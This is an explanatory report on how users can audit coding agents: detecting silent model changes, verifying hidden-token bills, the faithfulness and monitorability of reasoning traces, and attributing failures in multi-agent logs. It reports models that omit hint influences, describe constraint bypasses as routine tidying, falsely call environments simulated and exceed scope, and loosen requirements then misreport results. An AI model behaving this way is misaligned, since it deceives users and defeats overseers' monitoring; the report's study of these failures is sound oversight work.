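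Anthropic has made some of this easier to see. Since September 2025, Claude Code's transcript view has shown which model wrote each message. Users can also now choose to be asked each time before a message flagged by a safeguard causes a switch to another model. Since 4 November 2026, subagents have stopped instead of switching when this option is on. These features help when the program picks the wrong model. They would not expose a server that ran one model and reported the name of another, because users see only the name that Anthropic's software supplies.

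### What users can check on their own machines

All three changes behind the April complaints were in the Claude Code program or the instructions that came with it, and customers who used Anthropic's models directly through the API were unaffected. The program sends the effort setting with each request. It also sent the option that deleted old reasoning, and the 25-word limit was a sentence in the system prompt. Knowing where these changes were made is useful to anyone trying to detect the next one.

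An organisation can route Claude Code's traffic through its own gateway. If it had saved the requests and compared them between versions, it could probably have spotted all three changes soon after they arrived. It still would not have known whether the changes would make the agent worse; Anthropic had known about the length limit for weeks and misjudged its effect.

Comparing versions isn't always enough, because the company can change an installed program's behaviour through feature flags, which are settings the program fetches from the server. In November 2026, Anthropic added an option that stops Claude Code from fetching them, so every flag keeps its built-in value. A team that fixes the version, blocks flag updates and saves its requests has a reasonably stable program, though it still depends on whatever model the server runs.

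| Change | Where Anthropic made it | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| File names replaced by a count, January 2026 | Display on the user's machine | The screen, and a comparison with the session log |
| Lower default effort, March 2026 | Value the program sends | The dialog box, the effort display, saved requests |
| Lost reasoning, March 2026 | Option the program sends | Saved requests, usage limits running out sooner |
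| Limit on message length, April 2026 | System prompt | Saved requests, sometimes the local transcript |
| Weakened answers about AI development, June 2026 | Server | The system card, or a statistical comparison of answers |

### Testing whether the model has changed

When the change is on the server, an outsider can compare the service's answers with those of a reference model, without seeing inside the service. This is a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of observations could plausibly have come from the same source.

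Suppose a company sells access to an open model that anyone can download, and a customer suspects the company is running a cheaper one instead. She downloads the model, runs it with the same settings, and sends the prompt "Name a city" 100 times each to her copy and the company's service. Her copy returns "Paris" 35 times and the service returns it 60 times. If both were the same model, a gap this large would occur by chance only about four times in 10,000, so she has good reason to think something is different.

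Real answers are longer than one word, so the tester needs a way to score how much two texts differ. She can then use a permutation test:

1. Collect a set of answers from the service and a set from the reference model, using the same prompts.
2. Calculate how much the two sets differ.
3. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new sets and calculate the difference again. Repeat this 1,000 times or so.
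4. Count how often the random sets differ as much as the real ones did. If it happens only eight times in 1,000, the service and the reference are probably not the same.

For coding agents, a more useful score is whether the answer solves the task, but detecting a small decline in that score takes many tasks. Suppose an agent normally solves 80 per cent of a set of tasks and a change lowers this to 77 per cent, which is one way to read the 3 per cent drop that Anthropic found. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the decline, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, a tester would need about 2,900 tasks before the change and as many after it. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would take only about 80 tasks on each side. Running the same tasks both times reduces these numbers somewhat, but a developer who gives an agent ten jobs a day still has little hope of proving a 3-point decline from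 her own experience, even if she is right that the agent got worse.

The bigger obstacle is finding something to compare the service with. Nobody outside Anthropic can run Fable 5 on their own computers, so a tester can only compare the service with its own past answers, or with the same model bought through another channel. The past answers must date from before the change, so someone has to start saving them before suspecting a problem. A fault may also be limited to one channel. A test of Anthropic's API in March would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code was losing its reasoning.

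A positive result indicates that the answers come from a different distribution. The cause could be a new system prompt, a different sampling setting or a smaller model, and the new answers might be better. A daily test with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm will produce about 18 false alarms a year.

The test can miss changes that affect few requests. If a safeguard affects 0.03 per cent of traffic, a tester who sends 1,000 randomly chosen requests has a 74 per cent chance of never triggering it. Questions about training language models would be more likely to trigger it, but the tester would have to know to ask about that subject. A provider could also cheat by trying to recognise test prompts and sending only those to the better model, though this is harder when the prompts resemble ordinary work.

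### Checking a bill for hidden tokens

Hidden reasoning causes a separate problem with billing, because customers pay by the token for text that they can't count. Suppose a provider charges 10 dollars per million output tokens, and a model writes 9,500 tokens of hidden reasoning and a visible answer of 500 tokens. The customer pays 10 cents for the 10,000 tokens, but she can check only the half-cent for the answer and has to trust the provider's count for the other 95 per cent of the bill.

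If the provider reported 20 per cent more hidden tokens than the model had written, the price would rise to 11.9 cents, and a million requests would cost the customer 119,000 dollars instead of 100,000. There is no evidence here that OpenAI or Anthropic does this, and a provider caught doing it would lose much more than it had gained. An honest mistake is easier to imagine. In March 2026, Anthropic fixed a caching fault in its toolkit for programmers and said that the fix cut the cost of input tokens by a factor of up to 12. That fault had reached a released product even though customers can read most of their own input, which they cannot do with hidden tokens.

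Customers can roughly check the number of reasoning tokens a provider reports. A model produces text at a limited speed, so a reply that arrives after ten seconds is unlikely to contain 50,000 tokens of reasoning. If the provider returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, as OpenAI does for Codex, the size of the block may indicate roughly how much reasoning it contains, unless the provider adds padding. Either method might catch a tenfold error, but a 20 per cent error would probably be indistinguishable from normal variation.

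A stricter check needs the provider's cooperation. It could use a hash tree, a standard cryptographic tool that lets someone commit to a long text without revealing it. The provider would divide the hidden reasoning into passages and calculate a short fingerprint of each one. It would then combine the fingerprints in pairs, repeatedly, until one fingerprint represented the whole text. The customer would receive this fingerprint with the bill. Later, an independent auditor could ask for a few passages chosen at random and check them against the fingerprint. The provider could not rewrite them in the meantime, because any change would alter the final fingerprint.

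This proves that the text existed when the provider sent the bill, but the provider could have padded it with junk. So the auditor must also read the passages and judge whether they relate to the task. In the example above, the padded bill lists 11,400 hidden tokens, of which 1,900 are false. That makes 114 passages of 100 tokens each, 19 of them junk. An auditor who opened 20 at random and could always recognise junk would find at least one junk passage about 98 per cent of the time.

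To get that certainty, the provider would have to show the auditor more than a sixth of the reasoning it wants to keep secret. It could expose less by opening fewer passages per request and spreading the audit over many requests, which would still reveal systematic padding. The method cannot detect when a model reasons for longer than it needs to. Those tokens are real and on topic, and the customer pays for them, but no fingerprint can show whether a shorter trace would have led to the same code.

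## Would a readable reasoning trace tell users why an agent acted?

If OpenAI and Anthropic showed users the full reasoning trace, users could often see what an agent had noticed, assumed and planned, but they couldn't rely on the trace to learn why the agent acted. A model can write a clear, sensible trace that leaves out whatever determined its answer, and researchers have measured how often this happens.

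Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what caused the model's output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four conditions for it, including that the steps in the trace influence the result and that the trace discloses every critical cause. A trace can be easy to read and fail both. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly distinguishes legibility, whether a reader can follow the trace, from coverage, whether the trace includes everything relevant. Decrypting a trace would let users read it, but it wouldn't add anything the model had left out.

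### Planting a hint

Researchers can't normally check a trace against the real cause of an answer, because they don't know the real cause. They get round this by planting one:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer, say C.
2. She asks the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A.
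3. If the model now answers A, she concludes that the hint changed its answer. If it stays with C or moves to B or D, she drops the case.
4. She reads the trace from the second run, or has another model read it, to see whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which the trace acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and 50 of the traces acknowledge it, the rate is 25 per cent.

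The design is based on a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that they compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the traces contained no mention of it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces acknowledged six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the traces acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete. When training had taught a model to exploit hints for a higher reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a single figure for the study, under 20 per cent, which doesn't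 match either model's rate and may refer to a different part of the results. Both models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about the agents people use today.

### Newer results

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

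The kind of hint mattered a lot:

| Hint | What the model read | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags that seem to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic marking system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

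The lowest rate is relevant to anyone who runs coding agents for hours at a time, because an agent deep into a job is always reading its own earlier conclusions, and the traces in this test mentioned that kind of influence least often. A multiple-choice exam is very different from a coding session, so the figure may not apply to coding agents.

These percentages also depend heavily on how the traces are judged. Young got the rates above by asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the answer depended on the hint. A second method accepted any trace containing certain keywords and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. A trace in which the model mentions the professor and then claims to have worked out the answer independently could pass the keyword test and fail Sonnet's.

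DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent for faithfulness in Young's study, against 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young suggests three reasons for the gap: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge applied a broader standard. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models within one study, but they don't support a general claim such as "reasoning traces are 70 per cent faithful".

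Unfaithful traces also occur when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ask a model whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. A model that answers yes both times, with an argument for each, is probably not getting its answers from the arguments. The paper also reports traces that contain no false reason but omit an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted the action from them. These traces would also leave a developer unable to tell why an agent made an odd edit.

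### When the model needs to write things down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that traces are worth preserving. The position paper has about 40 authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It focuses on monitorability, meaning how well someone reading the trace can detect that a model is misbehaving.

Part of their argument rests on how language models work. A model passes text through a fixed number of processing layers to produce each new token. It can't send a result from a late layer back to an early one, except by writing it down as a token and reading it again. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to go through the written trace, which serves as the model's working memory. On easier tasks the model could manage without the trace, but it often writes its reasoning down anyway. They considered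 this habit less dependable than the need to use the trace on harder tasks.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" accepts that traces are incomplete. Even on a hard task, some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the text. An incomplete trace can still be useful for monitoring, because one incriminating sentence is enough to raise an alarm, while an explanation has to identify the cause. Occasionally a sentence does both. The paper gives the example of a model that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", from which the account's owner can learn what went wrong and where to look.

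*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in its review of earlier research. Traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform well. At other times, the model settles on an answer early and keeps generating reasoning that no longer affects it. The trace of a long hunt for a bug is therefore probably more informative than the few lines an agent writes before it picks a software library, even though that quick choice may introduce a security flaw.

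### GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details. OpenAI had Astra carry out tasks, then asked a second model to read the trace and answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it.

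Astra's traces were less informative even when OpenAI did nothing to encourage concealment. They were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often omitted or weakened the evidence readers needed. Most of the gap disappeared when Astra wrote more, but it remained in a few tests, including a set of health questions into which OpenAI inserted extra information. This information shifted Astra's answers, but the traces contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Anthropic found the same failure in 2025 in much less capable models.

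One test used coding tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules. Astra's traces often described the workaround as ordinary modularisation (splitting code into separate parts), while Sol's more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't treat the difference as proof of deliberate concealment, but a developer skimming Astra's trace could easily mistake the workaround for routine tidying.

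Some results were better for Astra, the newer model. In two of the tests, including the health questions, its final answers mentioned the inserted information more often than Sol's did, so a user who read only the answer would have learned more from Astra.

OpenAI concludes that Astra has less need and less tendency to write out its reasoning. With the trace switched off, Astra can do many tasks that earlier models could not, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold. The argument from working memory therefore applies to fewer tasks. Very hard problems should still force a model to write out its reasoning, but they have to be harder than before, and much everyday programming may no longer be hard enough.

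OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions in the company's tests. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know why the agent rewrote her login page.

Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes text through the same layers repeatedly, so that more reasoning can happen without being put into words. They worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Companies would then have no readable trace to disclose.

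Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested models that replace written reasoning with a few sets of numbers, and tried to detect whether a hint had influenced the models' answers to maths and general questions. Their success depended more on the task, and on access to the model's internals, than on whether the reasoning was text. Losing the text may therefore affect a provider, which has access to the internals, less than its customers, who don't.

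### What a summary keeps and drops

Users of commercial coding agents currently get mostly a reasoning summary or nothing. A summary has an advantage over the full trace because few people will read tens of thousands of tokens to find out why a test failed. From a few lines, a user can see within seconds that the agent has misunderstood the job, while there is still time to stop it.

A summary of a reasoning trace can leave out a small but crucial detail. For example, an agent that has to run tests against a database might write in its trace, "I can't find a test database, so I'll assume the configured one is a copy", while the summary reads "Setting up the database and running the tests". The summary is accurate, but it omits the one assumption that the user would have corrected. If the agent then wipes the live customer records, the summary won't help her find out why.

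There is very little evidence on how well real summaries match the traces behind them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that hidden traces contained about five times as much reasoning as the summaries, and that some summaries missed the substance altogether. A summary is supposed to be shorter, so the ratio isn't a fault in itself. The missing substance is more worrying, because a user who sees only the summary can't tell that anything is missing.

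A summary also leaves out whatever the trace omits, and it can leave out more. If the trace mentions the real influence in 70 per cent of cases, which is close to Young's average, and the summary keeps four out of five of those mentions, the user would see the real influence in 56 per cent of cases.

This makes it hard to assess what providers say about their own models. In 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8's "verbalized reasoning is a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". That may well be true, but customers receive at most a summary of that reasoning, so they can't test the claim on their own sessions.

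### Are unfaithful traces worthless?

A trace can be useful evidence even when it leaves out the real cause of an action, so users can lose something when a provider hides it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, makes this case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its experiments suggested that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR recommends thinking of a trace less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning.

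A second paper based on the same 12 models gives an idea of how much users lose when they see only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched traces and answers separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
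| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reader would have found the hint mentioned in about a third of cases from the answers alone, and in 88 per cent from the answers and traces together. The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b, one of the OpenAI models that show their raw trace. It mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

The second figure is probably too high. Young counted words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which also appear in ordinary reasoning, and a trace of several thousand tokens is more likely to contain one than a short answer. But the word list alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

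A trace can also help a developer repair software without revealing why the agent acted. For example, an agent might delete a folder and write in its trace that no other part of the program uses it. The developer searches the code and finds two places that do, so she knows the claim was false and can restore the folder and correct the agent's instructions. The model might have deleted the folder for some other reason, but she didn't need to know that to find the mistake.

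According to the Astra system card, the UK AI Security Institute noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their permitted scope. The Institute was unsure how far such statements influence Astra's actions. But a security team that reads "this server is simulated" in a trace can check the server within minutes and then block the agent's access to it, whatever the model's reason for acting.

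A suspicious sentence in a trace therefore gives the user something to check, but people easily forget that the absence of one doesn't prove the agent behaved properly. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the explainability paper, estimated that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent research papers using written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. If specialists make that mistake, developers working to a deadline probably will too.

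### An account of oneself and an order to someone else

The instructions that Codex now encrypts are a different kind of evidence from a reasoning trace, which may not match what went on inside the model. A parent agent writes these instructions as input for a subagent, so an authentic copy shows what the subagent was told, whether or not the instructions were true or sensible.

For example, a parent agent might write: "The user has approved removing the old billing tables. Delete them," when the user approved no such thing. The instruction is false, but it proves what the subagent was told and shows that the mistake existed before the subagent did anything. If the user can read only the subagent's trace, and reads there that "the user has approved the deletion", she can't tell whether the parent supplied this claim or the subagent made it up. So if a provider published every reasoning trace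 but kept the instructions secret, she still wouldn't know which agent went wrong.

She can't learn from the instruction why the parent wrote it. For that she would need the parent's trace, which has all the weaknesses described above. The instruction also doesn't show how the subagent interpreted it, or what else the subagent had read, such as the parent's conversation with the user.

All this depends on the log containing the exact text sent to the subagent. If the model had to write the task again for the log, as it might under Remizov's proposal, the second version would be the model's account of what it told the subagent, and it could be unfaithful in the same way as a reasoning trace.

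## Can anyone find the cause of a failure when agents' instructions are unreadable?

Users can sometimes find the cause of a failure without being able to read the agents' instructions. They can usually tell from the commands and outputs in the session log whether a tool crashed or edited the wrong file. It is much harder to tell whether the parent agent gave a bad instruction or the subagent didn't follow a good one, because both can lead to the same commands and the same damage.

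The cause of a failure can be hard to find even when the logs are readable. In tests from October 2026 using logs with no encrypted text, the best current models found the step that caused the failure in about half of short runs and fewer than 40 per cent of longer ones.

### Finding the cause in readable logs

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Experts studied 150 traces closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories, which include flaws in a system's design and problems between agents. To check that others could apply these labels consistently, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used a language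 model to label traces on a larger scale.

These categories can help someone design a better system, but a developer with a broken program needs to know which agent went wrong in her own run, and when. Researchers call this problem failure attribution.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could find the cause of a failure. They built Who&When, a set of logs of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer general research questions. In each log, the model had to find the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A misspelled search term that the agent corrects a moment later would not count as decisive.

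Finding the cause of a failure is hard for people too. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, roughly 27 minutes on each failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion, so the answers treated as correct partly reflect their judgement.

GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5 per cent of cases when given the whole log at once. Its best result for finding the decisive step was only 14.2 per cent, when it was given the log one step at a time. In logs of more than 90 steps, it almost never found the decisive step. A coding session with hundreds of tool calls would produce an even longer log.

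Newer models are much better at attributing failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on logs from Who&When. The short logs in the set average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
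|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the small differences between models mean little. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in finding the step in long logs would be a single log. The improvement since 2025 is too large to dismiss this way, because GPT-4o's best result on that task was about 9 per cent.

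Zheng and colleagues also got better results from small models that anyone can download by training a simple classifier on the numbers inside a model as it read a log. With one version of Alibaba's Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 48 per cent of short logs, compared with at most 14 per cent when they asked the model directly. Attribution may therefore improve without better models, but this method still requires logs the model can read and labelled failures to train the classifier.

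### What happens when the agents' inputs are missing

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the missing input matters. They collected 220 failures from three systems, 44 of them from the coding agent SWE-Agent, and recorded the full input to every step, including the task, messages from other agents and any background text the system had added. They then removed some of the records and had an AI investigator look for the cause.

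| Records the investigator had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system and its agents | 57% | 23% |
| No agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither of these | 54% | 17% |

Without the inputs, the investigator was about a third less accurate at identifying the step that caused the failure. Chen and colleagues also estimated that at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When cannot be attributed reliably from the agents' outputs alone.

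The experiment by Chen and colleagues is the closest available measurement of what a user loses when Codex encrypts instructions between agents, but the real loss could be smaller or larger. They removed everything the agents had read, whereas a Codex user can still read her own request and the output of every command. But their reduced logs still contained what the parent agent had written, which would normally include the kind of instruction that Codex encrypts.

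Bad instructions also tend to come early in a run, and early mistakes can be hard to trace. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, the investigator found the decisive step in 52 per cent of cases when that step fell in the last third of the run, but in only 8 per cent when it fell in the first third. A poor division of the work may not cause visible trouble until another agent has built on it for some time.

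Some newer methods rely on the text that Codex now encrypts. *CoLFA* (2026) judges an agent's action by comparing it with the most recent message in which another agent assigned that agent work. It can't make this comparison if the message is encrypted.

### A broken login module

Suppose a user asks Codex to rewrite an app's login module without changing its public interface, meaning the functions that other parts of the app call. The parent agent gives the job to a subagent. Afterwards, the main login function requires a piece of information that the mobile app doesn't send, so nobody can log in from a phone. There are three possible causes:

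- The parent failed to pass on the constraint.
- The subagent knew about the constraint and ignored it.
- A tool failed, for example by changing more code than the subagent had asked it to.

The right fix depends on the cause. If the parent dropped the constraint, the user might ask it to repeat her exact words in every assignment. If the subagent ignored it, she might choose a different model for subagents. If the editing tool was faulty, it would need repair or replacement.

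Parent agents do sometimes change constraints. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with agents built on Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and found that agents handing over part of a job sometimes dropped, narrowed or broadened its constraints, such as a price ceiling or a required approval. They don't estimate how often this happens. Their agents also worked for different people or organisations, while a Codex parent and subagent work for the same user. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its coding agents had loosened a requirement when handing a job to a subagent and had then misreported the result to the user, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

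A simple calculation using Bayes' rule shows how much each record could help the user. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for Codex. She starts by giving each cause a probability of one third. For each new piece of evidence, she multiplies each cause's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that cause were the real one, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

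If all three causes were equally likely to break the interface, seeing it broken doesn't help her identify the cause, and the probability of each stays at one third.

Now suppose she can read the parent's instruction, and it doesn't mention the interface. If the parent failed to pass on the constraint, the chance of seeing such an instruction is 0.9 rather than 1, because the parent might have mentioned the interface too vaguely for the subagent to understand. Under each of the other causes, the chance is 0.05, since the subagent could have learned of the constraint from the user's request. Multiplying each chance by the starting probability of one third gives 0.3 for the parent and about 0.017 for each of the others, so the probability that the parent was at fault rises to 90 per cent.

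If the instruction is encrypted, she can check the tool log. Suppose it shows that every tool did exactly what the subagent asked. The chance of such a log might be 0.95 if one of the agents was at fault and 0.1 if a tool was, because a log can miss a tool's fault. The table gives the results to the nearest per cent. Its last two rows treat the tool log and the instruction as independent evidence.

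| What the user can read | Parent dropped the constraint | Subagent ignored it | Tool failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the broken interface | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| An instruction without the constraint | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| A clean tool log, with the instruction encrypted | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| A clean tool log and an instruction without the constraint | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| A clean tool log and an instruction with the constraint | 9% | 83% | 9% |

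The tool log nearly rules out the tool as the cause, but leaves the parent agent and the subagent equally likely to be at fault. More clean tool logs wouldn't help, because they look the same whichever agent was at fault. The parent's instruction would point clearly to the subagent if it contained the constraint, and to the parent if it didn't.

### What the other records can still show

Real logs are often more informative than the one in this example. The table below shows which records could help the user if Codex had encrypted the instruction.

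| Record | What it helps to distinguish | Can the user read it? |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Whether she gave the constraint at all | Yes |
| Parent's instruction | A parent that dropped the constraint from a subagent that ignored it | No |
| How much of the conversation the subagent received | Whether it could have seen the constraint in the user's request | In the API's multi-agent mode, yes |
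| Tool calls and their output | A tool failure from a mistake by either agent | Yes |
| Code changes | A tool failure, when compared with the tool call; sometimes what the subagent knew | Yes |
| Subagent's reasoning | Whether it noticed the constraint | A summary at most |
| Subagent's final report | Sometimes whether it knew about the constraint | Yes |

The code changes can contain clues about whether the subagent had seen the constraint against changing the public interface. If it changed the login function and carefully updated the other code that calls it, it probably hadn't. A mistake made while trying to keep the old function working alongside the new one suggests that it had. The final report may also help, because a subagent that wrote "public interface unchanged" had presumably come across the constraint somewhere, even though the claim is false.

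These clues don't always show what the parent's instruction contained. If the subagent received the whole conversation, it could have read the constraint in the user's request even though the parent's instruction left it out.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a worse problem, in which the log records an agent's action but not that another agent started the task. Codex's log avoids this, but more detail about a subagent's commands wouldn't show what the parent agent asked it to do. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) tested attribution with different sets of records and similarly found that keeping more records is not enough unless they connect the assignment of a task to its consequences.

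### Running the job again

The user could also write the subagent's instruction herself, run the job 20 times with the constraint and 20 times without it, and count how often the interface breaks. If it breaks once with the constraint and 12 times without it, that seems to be strong evidence that the parent agent caused the failure, but she also needs to know how often the parent leaves constraints out of its instructions.

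If the parent drops the constraint in 10 of every 100 handoffs, those 10 would lead to about 6 broken interfaces, and the other 90 would lead to 4 or 5. The parent would then be the more likely cause, at 57 per cent. If it drops the constraint in only 2 of every 100 handoffs, that likelihood falls to about 20 per cent. She would normally estimate how often the parent drops constraints by reading a sample of past instructions, but encryption prevents that. She could read a different model's instructions instead, but that model might drop constraints more or less often.

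*AUDITA* (2026) proposes testing a suspected cause by rerunning the system from a saved point. The result is exact if investigators control the model and can fix its version and random choices. If the model runs on a provider's servers, as Codex's models do, they get only a statistical estimate. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, rerunning the system raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure only from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, even with complete records.

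### Causes that remain unclear with every record open

A user who could read every instruction might still blame the wrong agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error, because the agent that exposes a fault may have played no part in causing it. In the login example, the first error in the log would come from an agent that tests the mobile app, even though that agent did its job correctly.

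Researchers also disagree about what counts as the cause. Suppose the parent dropped the constraint, the subagent changed the interface, and a third agent, assigned to check the interface, approved the result. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, which here is probably the parent's instruction. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the failure was avoidable until it missed the change. Two investigators could therefore read the same complete log and blame different agents. Neither definition determines who is legally responsible for the damage.

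Sometimes no single step is to blame. The parent agent might write "keep the module compatible", meaning with the interface, while the subagent takes it to mean with the existing database. Both readings are reasonable, but together they break the app. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this diffuse causation. It argues that better record-keeping can solve two other problems, incomplete records and complete records in which the decisive step is hard to find. That seems right for incomplete records but is less convincing for complete ones, because Chen and colleagues' investigator had the agents' full inputs and outputs and still missed the decisive step in about 70 per cent of cases.

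Even so, a user who could read the word "compatible" would know what to change next time. If she can't read it, she can still add an automatic test that fails whenever the public interface changes. She can't count on the agents to run such a check themselves, since in Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs no agent checked what another agent had told it against a source without being prompted. The test would stop the broken login from reaching her customers, though it wouldn't show her which agent had made the mistake.

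## How does hiding an agent's workings affect users' trust?

Some users say they trust a coding agent, or the company behind it, less when the company hides how the agent works. In experiments, people who saw a model's reasoning or an explanation often accepted more of its answers but were seldom better at spotting the wrong ones. Showing users more of an agent's workings may therefore increase their trust without helping them catch its mistakes.

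### Trust and warranted trust

A user trusts an agent to the extent that she relies on its work without checking or redoing it. Her trust is warranted if it matches how reliable the work is. Otherwise, she releases faulty code or wastes time rewriting code that was fine. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses "appropriate trust" to mean trusting correct answers and distrusting incorrect ones.

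Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to a program, and 80 are good and 20 are faulty. The table gives invented figures for three ways the user might respond.

| What the user sees | Good changes she accepts | Faulty changes she accepts | Faulty share of what she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 20% |
| Reasoning that only persuades her | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 20% |
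| Reasoning that informs her | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 12% |

In the second row, she trusts the agent more than in the first but is no better at judging it. Her reliance matches the agent's reliability only in the third row. If a survey asked how much she trusted the agent, she might give the same answer in the second and third rows.

### Experiments with reasoning and explanations

Researchers observed the pattern in the second row before today's coding agents existed. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and others found in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions.

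Palod and colleagues tested the kinds of text that users of current models might see. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve, so they had to judge the answers from whatever else they could see. They earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

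| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

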